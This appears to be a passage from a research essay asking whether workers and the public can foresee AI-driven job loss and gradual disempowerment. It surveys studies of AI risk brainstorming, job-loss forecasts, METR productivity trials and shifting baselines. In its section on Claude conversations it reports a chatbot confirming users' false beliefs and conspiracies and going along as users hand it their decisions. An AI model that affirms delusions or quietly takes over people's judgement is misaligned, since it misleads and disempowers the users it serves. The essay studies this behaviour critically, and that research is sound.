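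The agents produced an average of 27 distinct risks per run for the toy and 47 for the griefbot. Without AI help, the experts as a group produced between 7 and 17 risks for each invention, and the laypeople between 14 and 20. Other experts then judged 93% of the agents' risks to be systemic. For the griefbot, they judged 43% of the laypeople's risks to be systemic but only 12% of the experts'. For the assisted-dying app, they judged all the experts' risks to be systemic. Laypeople therefore sometimes did better than experts at finding systemic risks, but neither group was consistently better.

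The agents' high score is less impressive because Fröhling and colleagues had instructed them to finish with a systemic consequence and told them what "systemic" meant. It is also easy to make a risk sound systemic by adding a large result to a small cause. For example, the agents listed "widespread social unrest and instability" among the risks from a companion chatbot.

None of the human participants' risks fell into the political or economic categories, which is some evidence against the claim that ordinary people are good at spotting changes in power. The choice of inventions partly explains this, because all four offer personal support. Even the agents found at most one political risk for each of three inventions, though they found five for the assisted-dying app. Also, a language model assigned each risk to a single category, so a risk with both social and economic effects might have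 counted only as social.

People found it easier to fill gaps in an existing list. When seven relevant specialists reviewed the agents' list of risks, they added 19 more. One asked whether a school or the police would ever find out if a child told the toy that someone was hurting them. Others warned that local governments could use the assisted-dying app to pressure vulnerable people, and that where women lacked healthcare and support, it might steer them towards death. These additions depended on knowing how institutions work and whom they fail. But they came from specialists, so we can't credit them to public participation.

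In *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks*, Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia (2026) connected AI agents in a network, where each agent played a role, such as parent, regulator or product manager, and passed its ideas to others. They compared the results with 244 risks of companion chatbots that 45 AI practitioners, including some civil society representatives, had listed in workshops. Only 108 of these risks (44%) matched one from any of the AI systems they tested, so an organisation relying on those systems alone would have missed more than half of what the practitioners listed.

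The network scored higher for novelty than simpler ways of using a language model. However, Zhou and colleagues scored only the matched risks, which practitioners had also thought of. The agent playing a parent received one of the highest scores for warning that a child might rely too much on a chatbot and fail to develop real relationships. The researchers acknowledge that earlier work had documented this kind of harm.

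In a second experiment, Zhou and colleagues used the agents to help people brainstorm. They divided 40 young chatbot users, most of them from non-Western backgrounds, into 11 teams. Five teams started from a list of practitioners' risks and six from a list of the agents' risks, and all then used the Futures Wheel. Teams with the agents' list found 21.1 risks on average, compared with 15.6 for the others. Both groups averaged 5.2 immediate consequences, so the difference came entirely from later steps in the chain.

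The gap was proportionally larger for socioeconomic and environmental risks, at 5.6 per team compared with 2.4. That category of MIT's taxonomy includes power centralisation as well as job loss and pollution, and Zhou and colleagues give no separate figure for power. With so few teams, one or two prolific ones could account for much of the difference. Every team also started from a list, so the experiment doesn't show what participants would have found without one. It does suggest that people fail to mention distant consequences partly because they are poorly prompted, and that better materials can help.

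Zhou and colleagues warn organisations not to submit the agents' output to regulators as a substitute for evidence from the people affected. Apart from any democratic objection, a practical reason is that a language model learns from what people have written. Its list may already include the published warnings of unions and campaigners, but it won't include a pay cut that translators have so far mentioned only to one another. If affected groups have an advantage over software, it is probably their knowledge of recent, local facts like this. But both teams asked about consumer products that most participants knew as users or not at all. A fairer test would ask translators about translation or benefits clerks about benefits, and compare their answers with an agent's.

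### Plausible stories and true ones

All these exercises measure the range of harms people can imagine, but they can't show which of those harms will happen. They can show that a group raises a harm missing from an expert list, or that one way of asking brings out more structural answers than another.

Researchers often ask whether a risk is plausible, which is easier to judge than whether it is real. The experts who rated the agents' risks for Fröhling and colleagues considered them fairly likely on average. The seven specialists interviewed about the risks were more sceptical of some. One doubted that griefbots could cause a collapse of social cohesion, and another thought it would be hard to justify blaming companies like these for a rise in suicides. Both outcomes are conceivable, but the evidence tying them to their supposed causes is weak.

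*Using Scenario-Writing for Identifying and Mitigating Impacts of Generative AI* (2024), a workshop paper, describes anticipation as thinking about possible futures more than evaluating measurable evidence. It is meant to help people choose which future they want, and scenario-writing does not guarantee accurate predictions. Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos (2026) have since turned the approach into a guidebook for scientists and policymakers, *Scenario-based sociotechnical envisioning (SSE)*. They argue that it makes risk assessments more inclusive and helps identify effects before they occur.

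Testing whether participants' stories anticipate real developments would require comparing them with later events, and most stories are too vague for that. A story in which chatbots take people's jobs will come true for somebody, whatever happens to employment overall. Researchers could ask each writer to add a dated prediction, for example that most translation agencies will have cut their rates within two years. They could then count false alarms as well as successes, and ask economists to predict the same things for comparison.

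### What organisations told the United Nations

Organisations decide for themselves what to raise in an open consultation, such as the one on the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The 1,534 written submissions that the United Nations received for its Global Dialogue on AI Governance in 2026 can show what organisations discuss when nobody gives them a list of risks.

The essay *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* reports a keyword count in which "cyber" appeared in 518 submissions (34%), "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" in 15 each, and "takeover" in one. Only 32 submissions discussed biological risks. The essay concludes that almost none of the organisations talk about existential risks. If so, that counts against the strongest case for participation, which is that civil society identifies catastrophic outcomes as well as local changes.

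However, these are the wrong words for finding structural risks. The list has no terms for power concentration, unemployment or surveillance, and a submission could set out the whole argument for gradual disempowerment without using the word "takeover". A ministry that feared dependence on three foreign cloud companies would be counted only if it also mentioned cybersecurity. Conversely, a submission that refers once to a cybersecurity agency is counted among the 518, even if it makes no argument about cyberattacks.

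The essay presents the figures as evidence about non-governmental organisations, although not all the submissions came from civil society. Its author also has a stake in the conclusion, as he acknowledges. He runs CeSIA, a French think tank that tries to persuade policymakers to take catastrophic AI risks seriously, and he argues that such work deserves more money. This doesn't make the counts wrong, but it may explain which words were counted.

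Some organisations also say less than they believe. The essay describes how about ten civil society organisations, most of which had signed a public call for limits on dangerous AI, made a joint submission to an international consultation. The final text named no specific risk, because the organisations feared that officials who disagreed about one would dismiss the whole document. CeSIA declined to sign and sent its own submission. An organisation that doesn't mention a risk in a consultation may therefore have left it out for tactical reasons, and a keyword count can't distinguish this from being unaware of the risk.

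Two people reading 150 randomly chosen submissions could estimate the share that discuss power concentration to within about eight percentage points. They could also separate civil society submissions from those of governments and companies, and note which submissions explain how power would shift and which only mention that it might.

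## Do workers' expectations of job loss come true?

Nobody can yet check whether the Americans who expect AI to leave fewer jobs in 20 years are right. But economists have several times compared workers' estimates of their chances of losing their own jobs within a year with what then happened, though not to study AI. Foreseeing the decline of a whole occupation takes different knowledge, and researchers have tested that ability only indirectly. Nobody seems to have tested whether workers can foresee a fall in labour's bargaining power across the economy.

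### What workers know about their own jobs

In 2008 an American company began selling private unemployment insurance. It stopped the next year, and industry consultants suggested that the buyers knew their own situation better than the insurer could. Economists call such knowledge *private information*. In *Knowledge of Future Job Loss and Implications for Unemployment Insurance*, Hendren (2017) looked for it in the Health and Retirement Study, which interviews Americans over 50 and their spouses about every two years. Interviewers asked workers for the percentage chance that they would lose their jobs in the next 12 months. At the next interview, they asked anyone who had left a job when and why, so Hendren could exclude people who had quit or retired.

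Across 26,640 answers, workers put the chance at 15.7% on average, but only 3.1% lost their job. They overestimated the risk about fivefold. Their answers could still be informative, provided that people who gave higher numbers lost their jobs more often. Hendren tested this with the equation

U = α + βZ + ΓX + ε

U is 1 if the person lost her job within the year and 0 if she didn't. Z is the chance of job loss she stated, and X is a set of facts an insurer could find out, such as her age, region, occupation, industry, wage and years in the job. β measures how much her answer adds to those facts in predicting job loss, α and Γ are constants fitted to the data, and ε is what remains unexplained.

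Hendren estimated β at 0.084. If two machinists have the same age, industry, wage and length of service, but one puts her chance of losing her job at 10% and the other at 60%, the more worried one is about four percentage points more likely to lose it. That is a large difference when the average risk is 3%. When Hendren left out the facts about people's jobs, β rose only to 0.096, so the answers mostly reflect something other than occupation, industry or pay. The more worried machinist may have heard, for example, that her firm is about to lose a contract. β was still about 0.07 when he compared each person's answers at different times, so the link isn't only due to habitual pessimists having insecure jobs.

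Most of these expected job losses still did not happen. On Hendren's fitted line, someone who put their chance of losing their job at 75% had an actual chance of about 8%. If people's answers were perfectly calibrated, the line's slope, β, would be 1. He also estimates that about 80% of the uncertainty about who will lose a job remains a year beforehand.

Stephens (2003), in *Job Loss Expectations, Realizations, and Household Consumption Behavior*, found that workers' expectations predicted job loss even after accounting for standard demographics. But he found little evidence that expecting the loss reduced its effect on household spending. Hendren found some signs that households prepared. Spouses of workers who put their chance of job loss above 50% were about two percentage points more likely to start working than spouses of workers who put it at zero. The average across all spouses was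 3.9%.

Dutch workers look much better calibrated than Americans if every ended contract counts as a job loss, but not if only those followed by unemployment benefit count. In *Job Loss Expectations, Durable Consumption and Household Finances* (2019), Pettinicchi and Vellekoop linked nearly 20,000 survey answers to official employment records, which don't depend on people remembering or admitting a spell out of work. Workers put the chance of losing their job at 17.7% on average, and 21.9% of them saw their contract end within a year. That second figure includes people who signed a new contract with the same employer or moved to another firm. Only 3.8% went on to receive unemployment benefit, and by that measure the Dutch overestimated the risk about as much as the Americans did. Pettinicchi and Vellekoop also found, as Hendren did, that individual answers helped predict job loss, especially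 when it led to unemployment.

### Fear follows use

None of this research was about AI, and a worker who hears rumours of a lost contract may know nothing about how AI will affect her trade. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) looks at whether people fear AI more in jobs where it does more of the work. It uses the company's interviews with Claude users and its records of the tasks people give Claude.

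In March 2026, Anthropic published a measure called *observed exposure*, roughly the share of an occupation's tasks that Claude already does in workplaces. A task counts fully if Claude does it automatically and half if Claude helps a person do it. Computer programmers score 75% and data entry keyers 67%. About 30% of American workers, including cooks and lifeguards, score zero.

For every ten points of exposure, the share of interviewees who said AI was replacing them, or soon would, rose by 1.3 percentage points. At that rate, a programmer would be about ten percentage points more likely than a lifeguard to describe such a threat. In a separate survey, *What is Work For?* (2026), 40% of white-collar workers were concerned about AI replacing their job over ten years, compared with 29% of manual and service workers. Earlier automation mostly threatened routine manual work, so people don't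 seem to be just repeating old fears about machines.

The interviews are a weak test, though. Nobody asked people directly whether their job was at risk, so Anthropic had Claude infer their occupations and fears from whatever they mentioned. The fears and the exposure scores also both come from Claude users. A programmer who watches Claude write her code will probably worry about her job, and her requests also raise the exposure score for programmers.

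In its March study, Anthropic found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers since late 2022, although its method could have detected a rise of about one percentage point. Claude users seem to know where people are using AI, but that doesn't mean they know where it will lead to job losses.

Among people whose work AI had sped up, those with the largest gains were the most worried. But people whom AI had slowed down were worried too. Some artists and writers found AI too rigid to help them, yet feared that its spread into creative work would leave them with fewer commissions.

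### Translators and illustrators

The Society of Authors, a British trade union whose members include translators and illustrators, ran a survey in January 2024 that received 787 replies, and published the results that April. Of the translators who replied, 36% said they had already lost work because of generative AI, and 43% said it had reduced the value of their income. Among illustrators, the figures were 26% and 37%.

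Economists found evidence of lost work before the union did. *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, which Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou circulated in the summer of 2023, examined a large online marketplace for freelancers. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, freelancers in the writing jobs it affected most got about 2% fewer jobs a month and earned about 5% less than other freelancers. The study found similar effects from image generators. Translators had presumably noticed before their union asked them, but the union's figures came 14 months after ChatGPT's release and at least five months after the economists' study.

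The union's figures look much larger because they count everyone who lost any work, while the economists measured the average loss. If 36% of translators each lost a seventh of their income and the rest lost nothing, average income would fall by about 5%, so the two results are compatible, though they cover different people. Union members who had lost work also had more reason to fill in the survey, so the true share who lost work was probably lower.

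Later research supports the translators' view that technology was reducing demand for their work, but suggests that generative AI may not have been the only cause. Carl Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes, in *Lost in Translation* (2025), compared local labour markets in the United States between 2010 and 2023. Translators' employment grew more slowly where people used Google Translate more. Machine translation was thus reducing demand for translators years before ChatGPT, and it may have caused some of the losses that they blamed on generative AI.

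### Jobs that employers never advertised

The best-known evidence on employees comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses payroll records covering between 3.5 and 5 million American workers each month. The records include only full-time employees, so they miss most freelance translators. The first results came out in August 2025, and a revision with data up to June 2026 followed a year later.

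The economists sort occupations into five equal groups by how much of the work AI could do. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young workers in the exposed groups at the start, there were 89 at the end, 19% fewer than the 110 there would have been if their employment had grown as fast as in the other groups. This shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and the economists found no sign of widespread job losses.

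Critics have suggested other causes, such as the rise in interest rates that began in 2022. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), the same economists replied that interest rates poorly explain a fall concentrated in entry-level hiring. The gap also kept widening long after rates peaked. Other objections are harder to answer. Some of the divergence between more and less exposed occupations began before ChatGPT, and it shrinks when the economists account for education. It is also larger in their payroll sample than in national surveys. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators, not as estimates of what AI has caused.

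Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in summer 2026 compared with either earlier summers or other groups of workers. This needn't contradict the payroll data, because a graduate who can't find work as a programmer may take a job in a shop or go back to university, and statisticians won't count her as unemployed in either case.

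Danish records come closer to isolating AI's effect because they show which firms adopted it. In *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026) compared each firm's employment with its earlier trend. By late 2025, employment at firms that first used AI in 2023 had fallen 11% further behind that trend than employment at firms that hadn't. The whole gap came from firms with fewer than 100 full-time staff. Adopters might differ from other firms in ways the records don't show, but as in the United States, they hired fewer people and did not lay more people off.

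Stephens and Hendren used a question that asks people whether they will lose their current job. A 23-year-old who never gets an interview has no job to lose, and a senior programmer whose firm has stopped recruiting may correctly answer that her own position is safe. In the summer of 2026, the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon surveyed 1,250 American workers. Only about 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, and about three times as many said AI had helped them get a promotion, according to SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026). Those answers could be accurate and still leave out the main change, which is reduced hiring.

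Young applicants experience this change, but each sees only their own rejections, which could have many causes. University careers offices see hundreds of applications and might spot a pattern sooner. In Anthropic's interviews, early-career workers were much more likely than senior ones to fear displacement, which fits the payroll data. But the interviews took place in December 2025, four months after the payroll study first appeared, so the young workers who worried may have noticed the drop in openings themselves or read about it.

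### Hinton and the radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it was "completely obvious" that AI would outperform radiologists within five years, or ten at most.

Ten years later, *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that the United States had about 10% more active radiologists but still too few. Employers were advertising 7,469 posts in May 2026, and average pay had reached $571,000 in 2025. Training after medical school takes six or seven years, according to a radiology trainee in The New Republic, so a doctor who began in 2016 despite Hinton's prediction would have qualified in time for the shortage.

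Hinton's prediction was more accurate about the task of analysing images than about radiologists' jobs. *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* (Wu, 2026) describes how AI systems now detect abnormalities, measure tumours and sometimes draft a preliminary interpretation. Hinton has since said that he was speaking only about analysing images. Joshua Gans, an economist who was at the conference, distinguishes Hinton's prediction about diagnosis, which was within his expertise, from his advice about training, which depended on many other factors. Radiologists spend only about a third of their time on diagnosis. They also supervise scans, advise other doctors and teach. Medicare and Medicaid, the main public health insurance programmes in the United States, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. AI has also made scans cheaper and faster, which is one reason doctors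 order more of them.

Radiologists knew most of this from their daily work, but about four in ten still feared that AI would replace them, according to a 2019 survey by Merel Huisman and colleagues of 1,041 radiologists and trainees, most of them in Europe. Respondents with only basic knowledge of AI were more likely to be afraid than those who knew more. The majority, who didn't fear replacement, have been right so far, at least if Europe has resembled the United States, though they also had a personal stake in their profession's survival.

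People outside the profession could get this right. In *Prediction Machines* (2018), Gans and his co-authors studied what radiologists do and listed five roles that people would keep in the short and medium term, including choosing which images to take and overriding the machine. They left open whether radiologists would fill those roles. Their advantage over Hinton was that they had looked at the whole job, which economists can learn about by asking the radiologists who do it.

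Outsiders' wider record of forecasting job loss is also poor, although one bad forecast doesn't show that they generally do worse than workers. Anthropic describes a prominent study that classed about a quarter of American jobs as vulnerable to moving abroad. Ten years later, most of those jobs had seen healthy growth. In *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk*, Frank, Ahn and Moro (2025) checked models of occupations' exposure to AI against American unemployment records from 2010 to 2020 and found that the individual models predicted poorly. Workers' forecasts for their own occupations would therefore be useful even if they were only moderately accurate. Testing their accuracy would mean asking people in many occupations for forecasts and comparing the answers with employment several years later, as Hendren did for single jobs.

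False alarms about an occupation also do damage. Tonie Reincke, a radiologist in Texas whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, worries that talk of replacement will put medical students off radiology and worsen the shortage.

### From one job to the whole economy

Workers' private information about their own jobs might still give early warning about an occupation if someone pooled it. Suppose a union polls 1,000 translators with permanent jobs each year, and their average stated chance of losing those jobs rises from 15% to 20%. Individual answers in Hendren's data have a standard deviation of about 25 points, but the margin of error on the change between two such polls would be only about two points, so the rise would be clear. If Hendren's β applied, it would correspond to an increase in actual job losses of just 0.4 percentage points, far too small to detect by counting dismissals among the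 same 1,000 people.

Hendren's β might not apply to an occupation's average, because it describes differences between individuals, and the average can change for reasons unrelated to private information. For example, a widely reported speech like Hinton's could raise everyone's answer at once. The union could check for this by seeing whether answers rose more at agencies that had bought new software. It would also have to ask about recruitment, since a poll about dismissals alone would miss a hiring freeze.

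A fall in labour's power across the economy is harder to test, partly because nobody knows yet whether AI is causing one. Economists would expect weaker bargaining power to affect pay eventually. But neither Brynjolfsson and colleagues nor Bonin and colleagues found that wages had responded, even where young people's employment or firms' hiring had fallen. Wages may respond later, and workers can lose power in ways that don't affect pay, so this evidence can't yet show whether workers who say AI is weakening labour everywhere are right.

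A worker's opinion of AI may have little to do with what happens in her workplace. *What is Work For?* grouped 6,224 people in several countries by what they want from work. Those who worked mainly for the money were the most anxious about AI's effects on society, while those who valued community or status worried more about their own jobs. If threats to people's own jobs directly caused their fears about society, the same group would probably have been the most worried about both.

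In the meantime, researchers could run a smaller test by asking union negotiators, who deal with bargaining power directly, to predict next year's pay settlements in their industry before talks begin. They could compare these predictions with those of labour economists, separately for industries that use a lot of AI and industries that use little. If the negotiators predicted better than the economists in the high-AI industries, that would show they can see power shifting in their industry a year ahead.

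## Do people notice their own loss of independence?

People know when they lose a job, but they may never notice that they are gradually letting software make their decisions, because each decision they hand over saves them some trouble. Gradual disempowerment would consist largely of changes like this, so people who can't see them in their own lives are unlikely to give early warning of it. The best evidence on whether people notice is indirect and mostly discouraging, and comes from chatbot conversations, a trial with programmers and research on how people judge change.

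### Letting a chatbot decide

In *Who's in Charge?*, Mrinank Sharma, Miles McCain, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud looked for situational disempowerment in about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, sampled at random from one week in December 2025. They distinguished three forms:

- *Reality distortion*: the user comes to believe something false, for example because Claude confirms that her colleagues are spying on her.
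- *Value judgment distortion*: she lets Claude decide what is right or what matters, such as whether her partner deserves another chance.
- *Action distortion*: she leaves an important action to Claude, for instance by sending a break-up message exactly as Claude wrote it, and the action doesn't fit her values.

The researchers could see only one conversation at a time, so they rarely knew what a user valued or what she did next. They therefore mostly measured *potential*, meaning that a conversation could lead to one of these outcomes. They compare this to a visit to a doctor, who controls both the prescription and much of what the patient knows about her illness. This creates potential for disempowerment even if the doctor acts entirely in the patient's interest. Losing a skill does not count as disempowerment by itself. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars can still get where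 she wants to go with satellite navigation.

A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded conversations with little relevance, such as coding help, leaving 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each remaining conversation's potential for each form of distortion as none, mild, moderate or severe. For reality distortion, failing to challenge a questionable belief counted as moderate and confirming a delusion counted as severe.

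To check Opus's ratings, one person rated 50 conversations for the three forms and for four risk factors, such as the user's vulnerability. Opus gave the same rating as the person 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. Coming within one level is easy on a four-level scale, because always answering "mild" would achieve it for every rating except "severe". The study's rates are therefore approximate.

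Each form of severe disempowerment potential appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Milder cases were much more common. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with under 1% of those about software development. Users generally took an active part, asking Claude what to do, what to write and whether they were in the wrong, and they usually accepted the answer. Anthropic describes them as voluntarily giving up their judgement while Claude went along.

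### Satisfied at the time

Sharma and colleagues used a separate dataset to find out how users felt about such conversations. Claude's users can rate a conversation thumbs up or thumbs down, and Anthropic keeps rated conversations longer than others. The researchers applied the same method to 563,612 rated conversations from October 2024 to November 2025. Overall, 79.8% of the ratings were positive.

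| Form of distortion | Severe potential, December sample | Signs that it happened, December sample | Ratings where potential was moderate or severe | Ratings where it seems to have happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgment | 1 in 2,100 | None found | Above average | Below average |
| Action | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 | Above average | Below average |

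Users gave better-than-average ratings to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential, for all three forms. If they had noticed that they were giving up their judgement, and minded, we would expect below-average ratings.

However, the ratings don't show whether people failed to notice or noticed and were content. In a separate test with invented conversations, a user who hasn't eaten by 1 p.m. asks the chatbot to "just decide for me". The grading software flagged a reply that told him to stop work and eat, but passed one that gave much the same advice and ended by asking what sounded doable to him. Many people would prefer the first reply, and they wouldn't necessarily be wrong.

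Timing may also explain part of the result. The share of ratings that were positive across all conversations rose from 76% in October 2024 to 84% a year later, while disempowerment potential became more common. Potentially disempowering conversations therefore came disproportionately from months with high ratings, but Sharma and colleagues compared them with the average for the whole period. This could produce a gap of up to about four percentage points even if disempowerment potential had no effect on ratings. The pattern did hold across all topics, so it isn't just that people rate personal conversations more generously than technical ones.

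Some people clearly recognised the problem once they had acted. Users who had sent messages drafted by Claude to partners or relatives wrote things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". The study doesn't show how common this regret is, because the researchers identified these cases partly by looking for expressions of regret. Someone who sent the message and never told Claude that she regretted it would probably not be counted. The selection also helps explain the low ratings in the last column, since people who regret a conversation will naturally rate it badly. The result for value judgments is weaker still, because the researchers had no confirmed example to test their method against.

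False beliefs are the exception in the table, and the most worrying case. Some users came to believe in elaborate conspiracies and then ended relationships or confronted the supposed conspirators. Most of them expressed continued belief rather than regret, and users in this category still gave above-average ratings. This is to be expected, because people who still hold a false belief don't recognise it as false. A survey that asks people whether AI has misled them will therefore miss those who are still misled.

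Dependence seems easier to notice. In one group of conversations, users described Claude as their only or main emotional outlet, and about half of them called this a problem but kept relying on Claude this way.

Ratings are also one way the public influences AI, because companies use people's preferences to train their models. Sharma and colleagues tested a *preference model*, which scores replies during training, on 360 invented conversations. Choosing the highest-scoring replies did not much change how often replies were disempowering. This kind of feedback would probably give a company little warning that people were losing independence.

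The study does not measure disempowerment across society, because someone who has accurate beliefs and acts on her own values may still have no influence over her employer or government. It is relevant to gradual disempowerment mainly because it shows that people can be satisfied with AI conversations that weaken their judgement.

### Faster or slower?

Researchers can measure how long a task takes, whereas whether a conversation has distorted someone's values is open to interpretation. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial by METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do. Sixteen experienced programmers listed real tasks from large software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each of the 246 tasks, the researchers decided at random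 whether the programmer could use AI. The trial ran from February to June 2025, and the programmers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

| | Change in time taken when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
| Programmers' forecast | 24% less |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

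Even after finishing the trial, the programmers were wrong about whether AI had helped them. Their forecasts of how long each task would take were fairly accurate, so they weren't bad at judging time in general. They had also reported the task times that revealed the slowdown, but didn't notice it, probably because nobody does the same task both with and without AI. Screen recordings showed that with AI they spent less time writing code and looking things up, and more time writing instructions, waiting and checking the output. Some said the work took less effort, which may have made them think it was faster.

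The experts' forecasts were wrong by nearly 60 percentage points, compared with 43 for the programmers. The people doing the work were more accurate than outsiders, but both groups got the direction wrong, and only measurement revealed the error.

The trial was small, with a wide confidence interval of 2% to 39% more time, and it measured speed rather than independence. Still, it shows that skilled people can use a tool for many hours and misjudge its effect on them. People may find it easier to judge monitoring software or automated scheduling, since they have less reason to be enthusiastic about a system their employer imposes.

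The tools and the results have both improved since then. In a second experiment, which began in August 2025, METR (2026) collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 programmers. The ten who had taken part in the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new participants took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR thinks the true gains were probably larger, so programmers who say AI speeds them up are now more likely to be right.

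METR could not measure the gains properly because too few programmers were willing to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One participant finished none of the tasks they had to do without AI. Another compared working without it to walking across a city after getting used to Uber. Lower pay was partly to blame, as METR had cut it from $150 to $50 an hour. This preference for a better tool removes the comparison that would reveal a loss of independence, though it isn't itself a sign of one. If the staff of a benefits office all use the same software and none will work without it, nobody can easily find out whether they still could.

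Programmers' own estimates remain hard to trust. METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median estimate of the increase in the value of their work was lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on how the question was worded. METR looked closely at seven people who reported at least a tenfold increase in value on two measures. It could see public work by two of them and concluded that both had exaggerated.

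### Getting used to it

The programmers misjudged a new tool within months. Over several years, people may also stop remarking on changes they do feel. Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, analysed 2.18 billion Twitter posts from the United States between 2014 and 2016. For each county and week, they compared the number of posts about the weather with local temperatures going back to the 1980s. People posted more when the weather was unusual for the place and season. But where a cold season had been unusually cold for more than five years in a row, they no longer found the cold worth mentioning. They seemed to judge what was normal by the weather of two to eight years earlier.

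However, people still minded the extreme temperatures. Moore and colleagues also measured the mood of posts that didn't mention the weather. Extreme temperatures still made these posts more negative after five to ten years, long after people had stopped commenting on the temperatures.

If people judge their influence at work in the same way, a steady loss will never look large to them. Suppose software takes over 3% of a benefits clerk's remaining decisions every year, and she always compares the present with four years ago. After ten years she will be making 26% fewer decisions than at the start, and after twenty years 46% fewer, but both times she will see a fall of only about 11%.

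The comparison with weather has limits. Twitter posts show what people thought worth mentioning, and they might say more if asked. In *Awareness of Environmental Change, Climate Variability, and Their Role*, a survey in two cities in southern Ghana, 79.5% of respondents said temperatures there had been rising, though some may have been repeating what they had heard about climate change. Dramatic events can also get people's attention. *Record-breaking heat days disproportionately influence heat perceptions* links record hot days in 2022 to a stronger impression that the year had been excessively hot, but finds no clear link between those days and belief in climate change. People may likewise notice a round of redundancies without connecting it to a longer decline in their bargaining power.

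Weather also varies a lot from year to year, which makes the trend hard to see, whereas a clerk may lose her discretion steadily and has a stronger reason to care. But anyone can look up the temperature, and few workplaces measure how much discretion their workers have.

People's standards can shift much faster than this. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed 21 students 1,000 dots, ranging from purple to blue, and asked whether each one was blue. After 200 dots, they made blue ones rarer for some of the students, who then began to call dots blue that they would earlier have called purple. In further studies, the same thing happened when the researchers told participants that blue dots would become rarer or paid them to be consistent. It also happened when participants judged whether faces were threatening or research proposals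 were unethical.

A spreading problem would presumably have the opposite effect. In one of the seven studies, blue dots became more common, and participants became less likely to call a borderline dot blue. By analogy, a warehouse worker who objected to cameras in 2020 may not think of them as surveillance once software times her every movement. The analogy goes far beyond the result, because Levari and colleagues tested an increase only with dots. A worker's view of surveillance also depends on arguments with colleagues and on what she has to lose.

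Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) note a different effect from other experiments, in which people searching for a target, usually in a picture, tend to miss more of the targets when these are rare. The first signs of a structural change are rare too, so workers might overlook them at first and be used to them by the time they are common. That combination would be the worst case for early warning, but no experiment has tested it on anything like a loss of influence.

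### Records and long memories

One reply is that all this concerns individuals. A union has old contracts, complaint files and members who have worked in the same place for thirty years, so it can compare the present with a fixed point in the past. Moore and colleagues' climate projections illustrate how much difference a fixed baseline can make. If greenhouse gas emissions are high, the United States becomes much hotter this century than it was from 1981 to 2010, but measured against a baseline that shifts as people get used to the heat, a typical year is only slightly warmer than expected and about a quarter of years are cooler.

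Old documents could help the benefits clerk in the same way. If an agreement from 2016 gave staff the power to waive a penalty, and the current software manual doesn't mention it, her union can show that staff have lost this power even if nobody in the office remembers having it. METR's first trial also supports the reply, because comparing the programmers' own time reports was enough to reveal the slowdown. Comparing workplaces can partly make up for missing records. A nurse who moves from a hospital without diagnostic software to one that relies on it will notice things her new colleagues no longer mention.

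Knowing about past mistakes may also help. In METR's survey, its own staff reported smaller gains in value from AI than any other group. METR leans towards thinking that they remembered the first trial and lowered their estimates. But they may have lowered them too far, or AI may help less with their work.

None of these studies examined a union, so the case for collective memory rests on analogy. Having many members is not enough, because members who get used to a change at the same rate make the same error. Records avoid this problem only for things somebody thought worth writing down. A contract lists the rate of pay, but probably nobody noted how often managers used to ask a nurse for her opinion.

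The officials who sort a union's complaints may also change their standards without realising it, as the students did with the dots. Telling them to be consistent might not help, but the union could check for a change by mixing complaints from ten years ago with this year's, removing the dates and asking its officials to rate how serious each one is. If they rated the old complaints as less serious than their predecessors had, the union would know that its standards had slipped, and roughly by how much.

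The most useful records of people's loss of independence are often held by someone else. Sharma and colleagues found that moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common in rated conversations with Claude between late 2024 and late 2025. No user could have observed that trend, and researchers could detect it only because Anthropic had kept the conversations. Even the researchers couldn't tell whether people were using Claude differently or different people were giving ratings. In workplaces, the employer or its software supplier usually holds the equivalent data. A union that wants to know how often scheduling software overrules a supervisor has to ask them for the logs or get its members to keep their own.

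## Case reports: workers on pay, monitoring and bargaining power

Workers often complain that new technology is lowering their pay or weakening their position, but outsiders can rarely check the complaint against records afterwards. The complaints of British handloom weavers in the early nineteenth century, Uber drivers in London and Amazon's warehouse workers can be checked, at least in part. These cases show what the workers understood at the time, what they got wrong and how long it took others to agree with them. They can't establish how often workers are right, since people remember such cases partly because the workers turned out to have a point.

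### The weavers and David Ricardo

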